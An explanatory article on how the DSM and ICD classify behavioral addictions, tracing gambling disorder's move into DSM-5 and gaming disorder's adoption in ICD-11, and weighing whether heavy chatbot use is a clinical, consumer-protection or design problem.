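# Behavioral addiction diagnoses and the regulation of chatbot dependence

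## Diagnostic manuals, behavioral addiction and chatbot dependence

A behavioral addiction is a pattern of repeated behavior, involving no drug, that clinicians consider similar to drug addiction because the person loses control over the behavior and continues despite harm. The American Psychiatric Association reclassified gambling disorder as an addiction in its diagnostic manual in 2013, and the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a diagnosis of gaming disorder in 2019. Researchers are debating whether some use of conversational AI, such as ChatGPT or the companion app Replika, is also a behavioral addiction. The term "chatbot dependence" covers heavy use of such systems that a person finds hard to reduce or relies on for comfort or thinking, and it does not imply a disorder.

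When someone cannot cut down on using a chatbot, the problem could be a matter for a doctor, a consumer regulator or the people who design the product. Who should handle it depends partly on what a psychiatric diagnosis is and who gets to create one.

### The two manuals

The American Psychiatric Association publishes the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM). Clinicians in the United States and much of the world use it to diagnose patients, and researchers use it so that different studies of depression, for example, define the condition the same way. The manual contains no treatment guidelines. More than 200 experts worked on the current edition, DSM-5-TR, a 2022 revision of the 2013 DSM-5. According to the association's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a steering committee and the association's Assembly and Board of Trustees must approve any change to the diagnostic criteria.

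The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is WHO's catalogue of diseases and causes of death, and it covers all of medicine. Its 11th revision, ICD-11, has more than 17,000 diagnostic categories. Governments oversee it through the World Health Assembly, though scientific societies and individual experts can also propose changes, and WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) counts more than 18,000 proposals processed so far. Its uses run well beyond the consulting room. Officials code death certificates with it, and health systems use the coded data WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD)*|

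 describes when they set payments and plan services.

WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation* sets two tests for adding a condition to the ICD. The category must be useful for the ICD's purposes, and there must be sufficient evidence that the condition exists. ICD-11 took effect in January 2022, but countries may keep using ICD-10 for as long as they need to, without penalty from WHO.

*Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* (Stein, Szatmari and colleagues, 2020) gives a partly historical explanation for why both the DSM and the ICD exist. The third DSM made diagnosis reliable enough to support research, and researchers quickly adopted its criteria. The developers of ICD-11's mental health chapter cared more about usefulness in ordinary clinics around the world. They also produced a fuller set of clinical guidelines, because the version for statistical reporting has too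 little detail to diagnose from.

American clinicians diagnose with DSM criteria but bill using codes from ICD-10-CM, the US adaptation of the older ICD-10. In September 2023, NCVHS (2023), a committee that advises the US government on health data, described the country as still evaluating ICD-11. A diagnosis can therefore be included in ICD-11 without having its own billing code in the United States.

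### Official diagnoses and conditions for further study

Official diagnoses are in Section II of the DSM. Section III has a chapter called "Conditions for Further Study", which lists proposals that researchers should test. The American Psychiatric Association's *Chapter 1. Use of the Manual* (2022) allows a clinician to mention one of these conditions when recording an "other specified" disorder, a category for patients who do not fit any standard diagnosis. It adds that doing so does not endorse the condition as a valid diagnosis.

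Gambling disorder is the only behavioral addiction among the DSM's official diagnoses. Internet gaming disorder is listed as a condition for further study. The American Psychiatric Association notes that this proposed diagnosis covers only gaming, not social media, smartphones or general internet use. Chatbot dependence has no official diagnosis of its own.

A clinician can still treat a struggling user for depression or anxiety that comes with the chatbot use. The DSM also has codes for problems that are not mental disorders, such as relationship distress or trouble at work, and these problems can be the reason for a visit.

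A list of symptoms is not enough for a diagnosis either. Most mental disorders have no blood test or scan, and mild symptoms often occur in people who are not ill. Many DSM diagnoses therefore require "clinically significant distress or impairment" in social life, work or another important area. The association calls this a difficult judgment and warns against mechanical use of the criteria by people without clinical training. A high score on an online questionnaire about chatbots is therefore not a diagnosis, even when the questions come from the DSM.

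The manuals also change over time. Before 1980, psychiatrists largely regarded drug and alcohol problems as signs of an underlying disorder, according to Robinson and Adinoff's *The Classification of Substance Use Disorders* (2016). Some critics make the same argument about gaming today. In January 2026, the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) presented proposals for the next version, including that clinicians assess functioning and quality of life as part of every complete diagnosis. If the association adopts that proposal, a heavy chatbot user's functioning and quality of life will matter even more in diagnosis.

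### Dependence, addiction, habit, enthusiasm and problematic use

Everyday speech runs these words together, and so, at times, does medicine.

*Physical dependence* is the body's adaptation to a drug, which causes withdrawal symptoms when the person stops taking it. Someone who has taken the antidepressant paroxetine for years may feel ill when coming off it, but does not crave it or go back to it after tapering off.

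*Addiction* is a loss of control over intense urges, so that the person keeps acting on them despite harm. A cocaine user who stops may not have the vomiting and sweating of heroin withdrawal, but may still have severe cravings and return to the drug even after losing a job because of it.

*Drug dependence is not addiction* (Szalavitz, Rigg and Wakeman, 2021) argues that confusing the two is harmful. Nearly everyone who takes opioids for months becomes physically dependent, but about 8 percent or fewer of patients on long-term opioids for pain become addicted. The paper cites a review of the records of 520 American veterans with diagnostic codes for opioid use, abuse or dependence. Only 57.7 percent showed clear signs of opioid use disorder, and nearly a fifth showed no sign of addiction and were taking prescribed opioids for chronic pain. The confusion arose partly because older editions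 of the DSM used "dependence" to mean addiction. The DSM-5 dropped that usage, but the ICD kept it.

They argue more broadly that needing something in order to function is not an illness. People with diabetes, for example, need insulin. By the same reasoning, working more slowly without a chatbot, or missing it when the service is down, is not in itself a sign of addiction.

A *habit* is a routine that a person follows without much thought and can drop easily. For example, an office worker has a chatbot tidy up her emails every morning, but writes them herself when it is offline.

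*Intense enthusiasm* takes up more of a person's time and attention but doesn't disrupt the rest of their life. For example, a man might play an online game all weekend and plan his next move on the train to work, but still keep his job and his friends. The association's page on gaming likewise distinguishes passionate engagement from pathology, and suggests that the difference may be distress.

The distinction between heavy involvement and harm also appears in survey data. In *Gaming and Social Media Addiction in University Students*, signs of heavy involvement were common among students who met the criteria for a disorder, but they predicted it poorly because many other students had them too. Signs of harm were rarer but much better predictors. This pattern is partly built in, since the criteria for the disorder included both kinds of sign. Still, it is a reason to be careful with any measure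 based mostly on hours of use or how much people like the activity.

*Problematic use* is the broadest term. It covers any use that causes a person trouble, whether or not it meets the criteria for a disorder. An example is a student who chats with a companion bot until three in the morning and keeps missing his first lecture. Calling every such case an illness can be criticized as overpathologizing, which means treating ordinary or merely intense behavior as disease. Critics have long accused psychiatric classification in general of doing this.

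### Three things called chatbot dependence

Research on chatbots has inherited this confusion and added to it. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers used "addiction", "dependence", "overreliance" and "compulsive use" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes with distinct meanings. One 2025 paper said that AI dependency was gaining recognition as a form of behavioral addiction, while another from that year said that dependence is generally less severe than addiction.

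Under the labels, the reviewers found three different subjects.

*Compulsive use* is the closest to addiction in the DSM's sense. The person keeps returning to the chatbot, tries to stop and fails, and neglects other parts of life. Researchers who study it tend to borrow their questions from work on gaming, social media or smartphones.

*Emotional reliance* is a bond in which a person turns to the system for comfort, closeness or support, may think of it as a friend or partner, and feels anxious or incomplete without it.

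*Reliance for thinking and decisions* means handing over mental work to the chatbot, as when a student no longer tries a problem before asking it or an employee accepts its judgment unchecked. The worry is that people will lose skill and independence, which can happen without any craving or affection.

One person can show all three, but if a study uses a single label for them, readers can't tell which one it measured. Dagnino and colleagues describe a questionnaire that included "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". Agreeing with the first statement suggests lost control and agreeing with the second suggests attachment, but agreeing with the third may only mean that the tool works well. Adding the answers together gives a score that nobody can interpret with confidence.

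The addiction model can also miss people who calmly prefer a chatbot to human company. Two of its standard signs, tolerance (needing more and more) and withdrawal, are of little use in detecting them. Dagnino and colleagues point out that a gambling machine does not adapt to the player's mood, while a chatbot can respond, agree and simulate understanding. Of the eight studies they found on emotional dependence, only three measured attachment itself; the rest relied on addiction scales. Delegating tasks to a chatbot, like using a calculator, may not be a problem. The reviewers would reserve concern for cases with real impairment, loss of control or distress.

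Researchers disagree about how closely even compulsive chatbot use resembles addiction. Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, argue that personalized responses and emotional validation foster dependency. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question the idea of ChatGPT addiction. Much of the disagreement is about whether people who report addiction-like symptoms are also impaired in their daily lives, which a symptom checklist alone cannot establish.

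### Three framings of the problem

People can frame any form of chatbot dependence as a clinical, consumer-protection or design problem. The table outlines each framing, but the exact legal tests vary by jurisdiction.

| Framing | Whom or what it acts on | What its supporters must prove | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | The individual user | This person has lost control and suffers significant distress or functional impairment that another condition does not explain better | Assessment and treatment |
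| Consumer protection | The company | The company misled users or treated them unfairly, and harm followed or was likely | Warnings, bans on a practice, fines or compensation |
| Design | The product | A particular feature makes use harder to stop or deepens reliance, and changing it would help | Different defaults, limits, or removal of the feature |

Suppose a man talks to a companion chatbot for four hours every night and has stopped seeing his friends. A psychiatrist would have to find out whether he has tried to cut down, how the habit has harmed him, and whether he was already depressed when it began. A regulator might never meet him, and would look at what the company promised, what it knew about the risks, and whether users could reasonably have avoided the harm. A designer would take one feature, such as a plea to stay that appears when he tries to log off, and compare people who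 see it with people who do not.

Clinical and regulatory remedies can overlap. A regulator may order a company to change a feature, and a company may add a prompt that points users to a clinician. But evidence that a user has a disorder is harder to use as evidence against a company, and vice versa. The man could be badly impaired even though the company deceived nobody and the product has no unusual features. A message at log-off could keep millions of people talking for ten minutes longer than they intended without making any of them ill.

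## How gambling became the first behavioral addiction in DSM-5

Psychiatry first recognized gambling problems as a disorder in 1980, when the DSM-III included pathological gambling as a diagnosis. Weinstock and Rash (2014) list the changes made in 2013 in *Clinical and Research Implications of Gambling Disorder in DSM-5*. The American Psychiatric Association renamed the diagnosis gambling disorder, moved it from the impulse-control disorders to a chapter on addictions, removed one of its ten criteria, and lowered the number needed for a diagnosis from five to four.

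The new name was the least controversial part of the change. The association wanted to drop the stigmatizing word "pathological". Petry, Bowden-Jones and George (2013), in *Proposed changes for substance use and gambling disorders in DSM-5*, explain why two familiar alternatives were not chosen. Clinicians associate "compulsive" with anxiety disorders, and researchers already used "problem gambling" for cases too mild to diagnose. Moving the diagnosis to the addictions needed more justification, because the DSM had never before grouped a behavior that doesn't involve a drug with them.

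### The criteria from 1980 to 1994

The DSM-III classified pathological gambling as an impulse control disorder, alongside kleptomania (an urge to steal) and pyromania (an urge to set fires). In these disorders, tension builds before the act, pleasure or relief comes with it, and guilt may follow. The gambling diagnosis required a chronic inability to resist gambling and at least three of seven other signs, five of which were about money, such as unpaid debts or borrowing from loan sharks. In *Should the scope of addictive behaviors be broadened to include pathological gambling?*, Petry (2006) reported knowing of no studies that had tested these criteria. The criteria seemed to rest on clinicians' impressions, and nearly all the gamblers clinicians evaluated at the time were men who bet illegally.

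The 1987 revision, DSM-III-R, brought gambling much closer to drug addiction by adapting the criteria for drug dependence. Tolerance became a need to bet more money, or bet more often, to get the desired excitement. Withdrawal became restlessness or irritability when the person could not gamble. Of the nine criteria, only "chasing", or going back to win lost money, had no equivalent for drugs. Even so, *Episodic and Binge Gambling* (Cowlishaw, Nespoli and colleagues, 2017) notes that the diagnosis stayed with the impulse-control disorders.

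The DSM-IV of 1994 partly returned to the earlier approach. Five of its ten gambling criteria closely matched those for substance dependence. The other five were chasing losses, gambling to escape bad moods, lying about gambling, breaking the law to pay for it, and relying on other people for bailouts. In *Reliability, Validity, and Classification Accuracy of the DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria*, Stinchfield, McCready and colleagues (2015) report that a literature review for the DSM-IV committee found few data beyond clinicians' opinions and anecdotes. The word "addiction" did not appear in the DSM-IV, even for heroin. According to Rosenthal (2022), who co-wrote the literature review, the objection was that "addiction" was a layperson's term and too hard to define.

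| Edition | Chapter | Needed for a diagnosis | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSM-III (1980) | Impulse control | Inability to resist gambling, plus 3 of 7 signs | First official diagnosis |
| DSM-III-R (1987) | Impulse control | 4 of 9 criteria | Criteria modeled on drug dependence |
| DSM-IV (1994) | Impulse control | 5 of 10 criteria | Escape and lying added; illegal acts and bailouts restored |
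| DSM-5 (2013) | Substance-related and addictive disorders | 4 of 9 criteria within 12 months | Illegal acts removed; threshold lowered |

### The nine criteria in DSM-5

The DSM-5 entry, which *Non-Substance-Related Disorders* (2014) reproduces, describes persistent and recurrent gambling that leads to clinically significant impairment or distress. The evidence for this is that the person meets at least four of nine criteria within 12 months. *Health-Related, Social and Cognitive Factors Explaining Gambling Addiction* gives the full list in everyday language. In short, the person:

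1. needs to bet larger and larger sums to get the excitement they want;
2. gets restless or irritable when trying to cut down or stop;
3. has tried again and again to control, reduce or stop gambling, and failed;
4. often has gambling on their mind, for example planning the next bet or how to pay for it;
5. often gambles when feeling distressed;
6. often returns another day to win back lost money;
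7. lies to hide how much they gamble;
8. has lost or endangered an important relationship, job or opportunity because of gambling;
9. relies on others for money when gambling has left them in a desperate financial situation.

If a manic episode (a period of abnormally high mood and energy) explains the gambling better, the diagnosis does not apply.

None of the nine criteria specifies an amount of money or a number of hours, so a person on a low income who bets small sums could meet six of them, while a wealthy person could lose large sums at the races and meet none.

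### The evidence for calling it an addiction

Charles O'Brien, who chaired the DSM-5 work group on addictions, argued for the move in Psychiatric News' *Gambling Disorder to Be Included in Addictions Chapter* (2013). He said that addiction is a disorder of the brain's reward system, and that it does not matter whether gambling, alcohol or another substance repeatedly activates that system. Petry, a member of the same work group, and her co-authors gave broader reasons, citing genetic and physiological overlap with substance disorders, frequent co-occurrence, and similar symptoms and treatments.

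The best genetic evidence came from American male twins who both served in the military during the Vietnam era. Among 6,718 of them, family factors (genes and a shared childhood together) explained 62 percent of the variation in pathological gambling. A further analysis found a modest overlap with alcohol dependence, which shared between 12 and 20 percent of the genetic variation in gambling risk. The overlap is not specific to addiction, since Potenza (2006), in *Should addictive disorders include non-substance-related conditions?*, notes that gambling also shares genetic contributions with major depression and antisocial behavior. Rash, Weinstock and Van Patten (2016), in *A review of gambling disorder and substance use disorders*, suggest that part of the overlap with alcohol may come from an inherited tendency to be impulsive. If so, the twin studies support gambling's old classification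 as an impulse-control disorder about as well as its new one as an addiction.

Gambling and substance disorders also occur together far more often than expected by chance. In one American survey, 25 percent of people with gambling disorder were currently dependent on alcohol, compared with 1.4 percent of everyone else. Lifetime estimates vary widely. One large national survey found that over 70 percent of pathological gamblers had had an alcohol disorder at some point, while a meta-analysis cited by Rash and colleagues put the figure at 28 percent for a broader group of problem gamblers.

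But about half of people with gambling disorder have also had a mood disorder, and between 41 and 60 percent have had an anxiety disorder, yet nobody proposes classifying gambling as an anxiety disorder for that reason. Petry concluded in 2006 that co-occurrence neither supports nor refutes the case for grouping gambling with addictions. She added that similar criteria for gambling and substance use disorders could inflate the rates of co-occurrence. For example, someone might report that both drinking and gambling had harmed a troubled marriage, which would count toward both diagnoses. Co-occurrence is a better argument for asking patients in drug clinics about gambling, since about 15 percent of them have had gambling disorder at some time.

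The work group relied most on brain findings when it explained its decision in public. O'Brien said that the same brain areas respond when gamblers or drug users see pictures connected with their addiction. Potenza describes an experiment in which people played a guessing game that simulated gambling. Pathological gamblers showed less activity than other players in the ventral striatum, part of the reward system, and the activity was weaker in those with more severe gambling problems. People with alcohol dependence showed a similar pattern while they waited to work for a cash reward.

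These studies show that gambling problems and drug problems involve some of the same circuits, but not that the circuits work this way only in addiction. Healthy adolescents also had less activity in the ventral striatum than young adults did, and people with bipolar disorder, like gamblers, had reduced activity in part of the prefrontal cortex. Findings on dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, conflicted. One team found lower levels in gamblers' spinal fluid than in other people's, and another found no difference. Three years after the DSM-5 appeared, Rash and colleagues wrote that researchers did not fully understand dopamine's role in gambling disorder.

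A brain scan of someone who already has a gambling disorder also can't show whether the difference in the brain or the gambling came first. Studying gambling may help researchers separate the causes of addiction from its effects, which is hard to do with cocaine and alcohol because they can damage the brain. *Disordered gambling*, a 2014 review, starts from the idea that gambling probably does no such damage, so the thinking problems that gamblers show may point to a vulnerability they already had. The review weighs that idea against brain-imaging data and treats it as unresolved.

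Gambling disorder and substance use disorders both usually begin in adolescence or early adulthood, both come and go, and many people recover without treatment. Earlier editions of the DSM presented pathological gambling as a progressive illness. The DSM-5 allows for episodes, and research supports the change. In studies reviewed by Weinstock and Rash, about a third of people who had ever had gambling disorder had not met the criteria in the past year, and few of them had sought professional help. Cowlishaw and colleagues surveyed 214 new patients at a London clinic, and 59 percent said they gambled in recurring episodes rather than continuously. Knowing the disorder's course helps clinicians decide how much treatment to offer and when, but it is weak evidence for where the disorder belongs, because depression also often starts early and comes and goes.

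Evidence from treatment is mixed on whether gambling disorder belongs with substance addictions. Most gambling treatments came from addiction care, including 12-step groups, cognitive behavioral therapy and motivational interviewing, in which a counselor helps people find their own reasons to change. Petry points out that clinicians use many of the same therapies for other psychiatric conditions, so their success with gamblers does not imply that gambling and substance addictions share a cause. Therapy that corrects irrational beliefs about betting has no direct parallel in treatment for drug use.

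Naltrexone blocks opioid receptors, and US regulators have approved it for alcohol and opioid dependence. In trials with pathological gamblers, it did better than a placebo and worked best in those who began with strong urges, which suggests that it acts on something gambling disorder shares with alcohol and opioid dependence. However, most drug trials for gambling were short and small, and as of 2014 US regulators had approved no medication for the disorder.

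Potenza also compared the addiction theory with two others. One was that pathological gambling was related to obsessive-compulsive disorder. The data did not support this, since a study in St. Louis found no association between the two disorders and their brain patterns differed. The other theory linked gambling to mood disorders, and Potenza thought it deserved more research. He judged that gambling was substantially similar to drug addiction but wanted further studies before anyone reclassified it.

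In *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions*, Vansteene, Poupon and colleagues (2026) identified 75 factors that researchers had studied in relation to gambling disorder, from personality traits to brain measures, and checked whether each had the same relationship with alcohol use disorder. They found the same relationship for 92 percent of the factors. This agreement is high, but they compared gambling disorder only with alcohol use disorder and with behaviors already discussed as possible addictions. Without a comparison such as depression, it is hard to know how much of the agreement is specific to addiction and how much is common to psychiatric disorders in general.

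### Why illegal acts went and the threshold fell

The work group removed the criterion about committing crimes to pay for gambling because it barely helped distinguish people with the disorder from people without it. In a community sample that Weinstock and Rash describe, over 60 percent of people who met eight to ten of the DSM-IV criteria had committed such crimes, compared with 0.4 percent of those who met one or two. By the time gamblers turned to fraud or theft, they nearly always had enough other symptoms for a diagnosis. Fewer than 3 percent of people with the DSM-IV diagnosis would have lost it if the work group had removed the criterion without also lowering the diagnostic threshold.

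Asking about crime also had practical problems. Stinchfield and colleagues give the example of a gambler who writes a bad check but doesn't consider it a crime because he intends to cover it later. Other gamblers keep quiet for fear of the consequences and tell their therapist months later. Crime still matters as a sign of severity, and the DSM-5 text mentions it under lying to conceal gambling.

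DSM-5 lowered the threshold for diagnosis from five criteria to four because the old threshold missed some people with the disorder. Three studies, from the United States, Canada and Spain, compared different thresholds. The researchers interviewed people in treatment for gambling and people from the general community, assumed that only the first group had the disorder, and looked for the threshold that best separated the two groups. Four criteria worked slightly better than five, mainly because the lower threshold missed fewer of the patients.

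The weakness of this method is that it uses treatment-seeking to identify who is ill. Weinstock and Rash call seeking treatment "a complex act". A man may enter treatment because his wife insists, while another with worse problems may stay away out of shame or because he cannot find a clinic. The test therefore partly measures who gets help. Weinstock and Rash would prefer a standard that combines reports from the gambler, a clinician and someone who knows the gambler well.

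Other checks also had problems. Petry, Blanco and colleagues, in *An empirical evaluation of proposed changes for gambling diagnosis in the DSM-5*, compared the proposed criteria with the DSM-IV diagnosis in five samples. The new criteria identified everyone the old ones did and wrongly included only 2 percent of the others. But both diagnoses came from the same questionnaire, so they were almost certain to agree closely. Stinchfield and colleagues later compared patients with community members again, using eight datasets and 3,247 people. They found modest gains, mostly from the lower threshold. Three of the datasets came from the studies that had originally supported the change, so this was only partly a new test.

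Together, the two revisions added some people to the diagnosis and removed hardly anyone. *A Comparison of DSM-IV-TR and DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for Gambling Disorder* (Jiménez-Murcia, Granero and colleagues, 2019) examined 2,081 people who sought treatment at a Barcelona hospital. Under the DSM-5, 107 of them gained the diagnosis and no one lost it, even though 23 percent of the patients had reported illegal acts. Those 107 had milder gambling problems and less psychological distress than the other patients. In a sample of 2,417 American residents that Rash and colleagues cite, the share with the disorder rose from 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

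### Two thresholds in one chapter

Gambling disorder now shares a chapter with alcohol and drug disorders, but a diagnosis requires meeting more criteria. Two criteria are not enough for gambling disorder, although Psychiatric News reported in 2013 that two were enough for every disorder in the chapter.

| | Alcohol and other substance use disorders | Gambling disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for a diagnosis | 2 of 11 criteria | 4 of 9 criteria |
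| Mild | 2–3 | 4–5 |
| Moderate | 4–5 | 6–7 |
| Severe | 6 or more | 8–9 |

Weinstock and Rash consider a person with three symptoms that appear on the lists for both alcohol use disorder and gambling disorder. Suppose a woman has repeatedly failed to cut down, is preoccupied with the activity, and has nearly lost her job over it. She has a mild alcohol use disorder if the activity is drinking, but no disorder if it is gambling. With a fourth symptom, she would have a moderate alcohol use disorder or a mild gambling disorder.

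The gap is even wider than it looks from the numbers, because alcohol use disorder has four criteria for harmful consequences, while gambling disorder has only one for harm to relationships, work or education. A drinker who neglects his job and damages his health can therefore meet two criteria, while a gambler who loses both his job and his marriage meets one.

The work group chose the different thresholds largely for continuity with the earlier diagnoses, not by comparing how much harm a mild drinking problem and a mild gambling problem cause. The DSM-IV had two substance diagnoses: abuse, which required one of four criteria, and dependence, which required three of seven. When the work group merged them, it looked for a cut-off that would identify roughly the same people as before. A cut-off of two criteria did this well, and Petry, Bowden-Jones and George add that it would also catch milder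 cases in primary care. Gambling had never had a milder "abuse" category, so the work group lowered its threshold from five.

Some people asked the work group to lower the gambling threshold to two or three criteria. The work group declined because that would have more than doubled the number of people with the disorder. It also worried about setting a low threshold for any behavioral addictions added later. There is a serious case for lowering the threshold, since people just below it report large gambling debts and suicidal thoughts, and some seek treatment. But many mild cases may clear up on their own, and a lower threshold could classify ordinary gambling as an illness. Weinstock and Rash call for studies that compare these gamblers directly with people who have a mild substance use disorder. Until then, there is no good reason to think that "mild" means the same thing for both disorders.

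### Votes, borrowed symptoms and a missing drug

Some critics object to how the association made the decision. Committee members voted on the changes, and an oversight committee had the final say. Weinstock and Rash, who broadly support the revisions, acknowledge that the DSM is a product of compromise and reflects "our current social and political views". But the same is true of every diagnosis in the manual, and of the earlier decisions to keep gambling among the impulse-control disorders. More research also supported the 2013 decisions than the earlier ones. A vote is still a reason to examine the evidence, which was better for removing the illegal-acts criterion than for moving the whole diagnosis.

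A harder objection is that the comparison with drugs is stretched. Gamblers do not take a substance, and chasing, one of their most common symptoms, has no direct equivalent in drug use. Drug users often feel much better after withdrawal, whereas a gambler who stops may have debts for years. Psychiatrists also partly created the similarity in symptoms when they copied the 1987 gambling criteria from those for drug dependence, so citing that similarity as a discovery would be circular.

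The borrowed criteria held up when researchers tried them out on gamblers. In two national surveys that Petry compares, 57 and 79 percent of pathological gamblers reported tolerance, and 71 and 48 percent reported withdrawal. Many gamblers therefore recognize these experiences, though their answers do not prove that a gambler's restlessness has the same cause as a heroin user's.

How much this matters depends on how addiction is defined. *Addiction and the Diagnostic Criteria for Pathological Gambling* describes a split in the field between those who would group disorders together only if they share a physical basis in the brain or genes and those who consider similar symptoms enough. Gambling fits the second standard well, subject to the caution about copying. The evidence that it met the first was promising but incomplete in 2013. An account based only on reward circuits might also miss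 the mistaken beliefs about chance that are particular to gambling, such as the feeling that a win is due after a run of losses. *Disordered gambling* suggests that these beliefs may help make gambling addictive without a drug.

Petry warned in 2006 that the label could add to gamblers' stigma, and that they might feel out of place in group therapy with drug users and drop out. But drug clinics were more likely than general mental health services to ask patients about gambling, and a shared category might bring gamblers more treatment and research money. These practical considerations are sensible reasons for how to organize a manual, but they are not evidence about what gambling disorder is.

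### Why gambling was admitted alone

Petry also worried that a category for behavioral addictions would become a catch-all. Researchers had already described addictions to television, work, exercise and chocolate. She noted that some excessive behaviors might fit better under another diagnosis. Two-thirds of Americans were overweight, but this did not mean that most Americans were addicted to food, and bingeing or purging might be better understood as part of an eating disorder.

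According to *Video Game Addiction in Gambling Disorder*, the work group also reviewed internet gaming, general internet use, shopping, exercise and work. It concluded that none had enough data to count as a mental disorder. There was a lot of research on gaming but no agreement on how to classify the problem, and little was known about how common it was or how it developed. Internet gaming disorder therefore became a condition for further study. Research on shopping and the other behaviors was at an even earlier stage. Separate groups within the association looked at sex and eating. *Delay Discounting in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions* reports that they found too little peer-reviewed evidence to classify either as an addiction.

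Some of these gaps remain. Vansteene and colleagues included 58 systematic reviews and meta-analyses on gambling disorder, but only 13 on exercise addiction, 11 on compulsive shopping and 4 on work addiction. For each of those three behaviors, they found data on fewer than a quarter of their 75 factors. Compulsive sexual behavior and binge eating have been studied more, and they matched gambling disorder on roughly 85 to 90 percent of the factors with data. The ICD-11 recognizes both as disorders but classes neither as an addiction.

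## How gaming disorder entered ICD-11 over objections

In 2013, the work group that moved gambling to the DSM-5's addictions chapter listed Internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. Six years later, WHO's member states adopted gaming disorder as a full diagnosis in ICD-11, although dozens of researchers, the games industry and the United States government had asked WHO to hold off.

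### The DSM-5 criteria

The work group reviewed more than 240 articles and visited a hospital in China, where the government had already defined Internet gaming as an addiction, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Internet gaming disorder and DSM 5*. Its members saw similarities to both gambling disorder and substance use disorders, and they proposed nine criteria, which *Exploring the prevalence of gaming disorder and Internet gaming disorder* (2020) lists. In plain language, the person:

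1. is highly preoccupied with gaming;
2. has withdrawal symptoms when not gaming;
3. needs more and more gaming (tolerance);
4. has tried to stop or cut down, and failed;
5. has lost interest in other hobbies or activities;
6. keeps gaming excessively despite the harm it does;
7. deceives other people about how much they play;
8. uses games to escape or relieve a bad mood;
9. has lost or endangered a relationship, a job or an educational opportunity because of gaming.

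The proposed diagnosis requires at least five of these within 12 months.

Seven of the nine DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder closely match those for gambling disorder. The other two, lost interest in other activities and continuing despite harm, replace chasing losses and relying on bailouts, and both resemble criteria for substance use disorders. Several of the gaming criteria therefore trace back to ones that psychiatrists adapted from drug dependence for gambling in 1987. Someone can reach the threshold of five criteria through preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, deception and escape, none of which describes damage to the person's life, but the DSM-5 separately requires clinically significant impairment or distress.

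According to OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, Petry and O'Brien of the DSM-5 work group said that before gaming could become a full diagnosis, researchers would have to identify the disorder's defining features, show that the criteria were reliable and valid across cultures, and establish how common the disorder was.

### How WHO arrived at gaming

WHO began its own work in 2014 by examining excessive use of the internet, computers, smartphones and similar devices, a much broader subject than gaming. WHO's *Inclusion of “gaming disorder” in ICD-11* (2018) attributes this work to concerns from professional groups, academics and clinicians. Experts then met roughly once a year, in Tokyo, Seoul, Hong Kong and Istanbul. In all, 66 experts from 25 countries took part.

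*Gaming disorder* (Saunders, Hao and colleagues, 2017) describes how these meetings narrowed the subject. Nearly everyone agreed that electronic games, especially online ones, were the greatest concern. The experts also decided to define disorders by what people did, such as gaming or gambling, rather than by the device they used. They used WHO-commissioned literature reviews to identify five central features of excessive gaming: impaired control, preoccupation, the growing priority of gaming in a person's life, craving, and continuing despite harm. They left tolerance and withdrawal out of the draft because nobody had yet shown that these were coherent and common experiences among gamers.

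In GamesIndustry.biz's *WHO expert defends gaming disorder listing*, Vladimir Poznyak, who coordinated WHO's work on substance abuse, said its experts had relied on published research, the commissioned reviews and clinical descriptions from different parts of the world. WHO did no new studies of its own. Poznyak said the experts were unanimous, but that a consensus among them did not mean a consensus among all researchers.

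Gaming disorder first appeared in a draft of ICD-11 in 2015, according to Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025) in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*. WHO released the new edition in mid-2018 and took it to its Executive Board in January 2019. The United States was the only member state to address gaming disorder directly, according to Health Policy Watch's *Including Gaming Disorder In Official WHO Classification Receives Civil Society Support*. Its delegates called the listing "premature", though they did not deny that the disorder might exist. They pointed to the DSM-5's more cautious decision and asked WHO to leave out the code until there was more evidence. The World Federation for Mental Health and two other organizations spoke in favor of the listing.

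On May 25, 2019, the World Health Assembly adopted ICD-11 with gaming disorder in it. The new edition took effect on January 1, 2022.

### The ICD-11 definition

CISMeF's *Gaming disorder*, an entry in a French medical catalogue, reproduces the official text. Gaming disorder is a persistent or recurrent pattern of playing digital or video games, online or offline, with three features:

1. The person has impaired control over gaming, for example over when they start, how often, how intensely and how long they play, when they stop, and in what circumstances they play.
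2. Gaming takes on increasing priority, until it comes before other interests and daily activities.
3. The person continues or plays even more despite negative consequences.

The pattern can be continuous or episodic. It must cause "marked distress or significant impairment" in at least one important part of the person's life, such as home, friendships, school or work. It must normally be evident for at least 12 months, but a clinician can diagnose the disorder sooner if the person meets all the other requirements and has severe symptoms.

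| | Internet gaming disorder (DSM-5) | Gaming disorder (ICD-11) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Condition for further study | Official diagnosis |
| Games covered | Mainly internet games | Online and offline games |
| Needed for a diagnosis | 5 of 9 criteria | All 3 features |
| Tolerance, withdrawal, deception, escape | Count toward the diagnosis | Not in the definition |
| Duration | 12 months | Normally at least 12 months |
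| Effect on the person | Clinically significant impairment or distress | Marked distress or significant impairment |

The ICD-11 definition of gaming disorder is a little broader than some of WHO's own explanations suggest. WHO's question-and-answer page says that the behavior must significantly impair a person's functioning, but the official text requires either marked distress or significant impairment. A woman who keeps up with her job and family but is deeply distressed that she cannot stop playing could therefore qualify.

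ICD-11 has a separate entry for *hazardous gaming*, for people who do not meet the requirements for gaming disorder. The 2026 version, reproduced in Find-A-Code's *QE22 Hazardous gaming*, covers gaming that appreciably raises the risk of physical or mental harm to the player or other people because of the hours spent playing, the neglect of other activities or risky behavior connected with the game. An example might be a truck driver who plays until four every morning and then goes to work, even if he could easily stop. The entry lets a health professional record the problem and give advice without diagnosing a disorder. It does not specify a number of hours. When journalists asked WHO what it meant by "excessive" gaming, a spokesperson referred them to this entry. GamesIndustry.biz complained that this did not quite answer the question.

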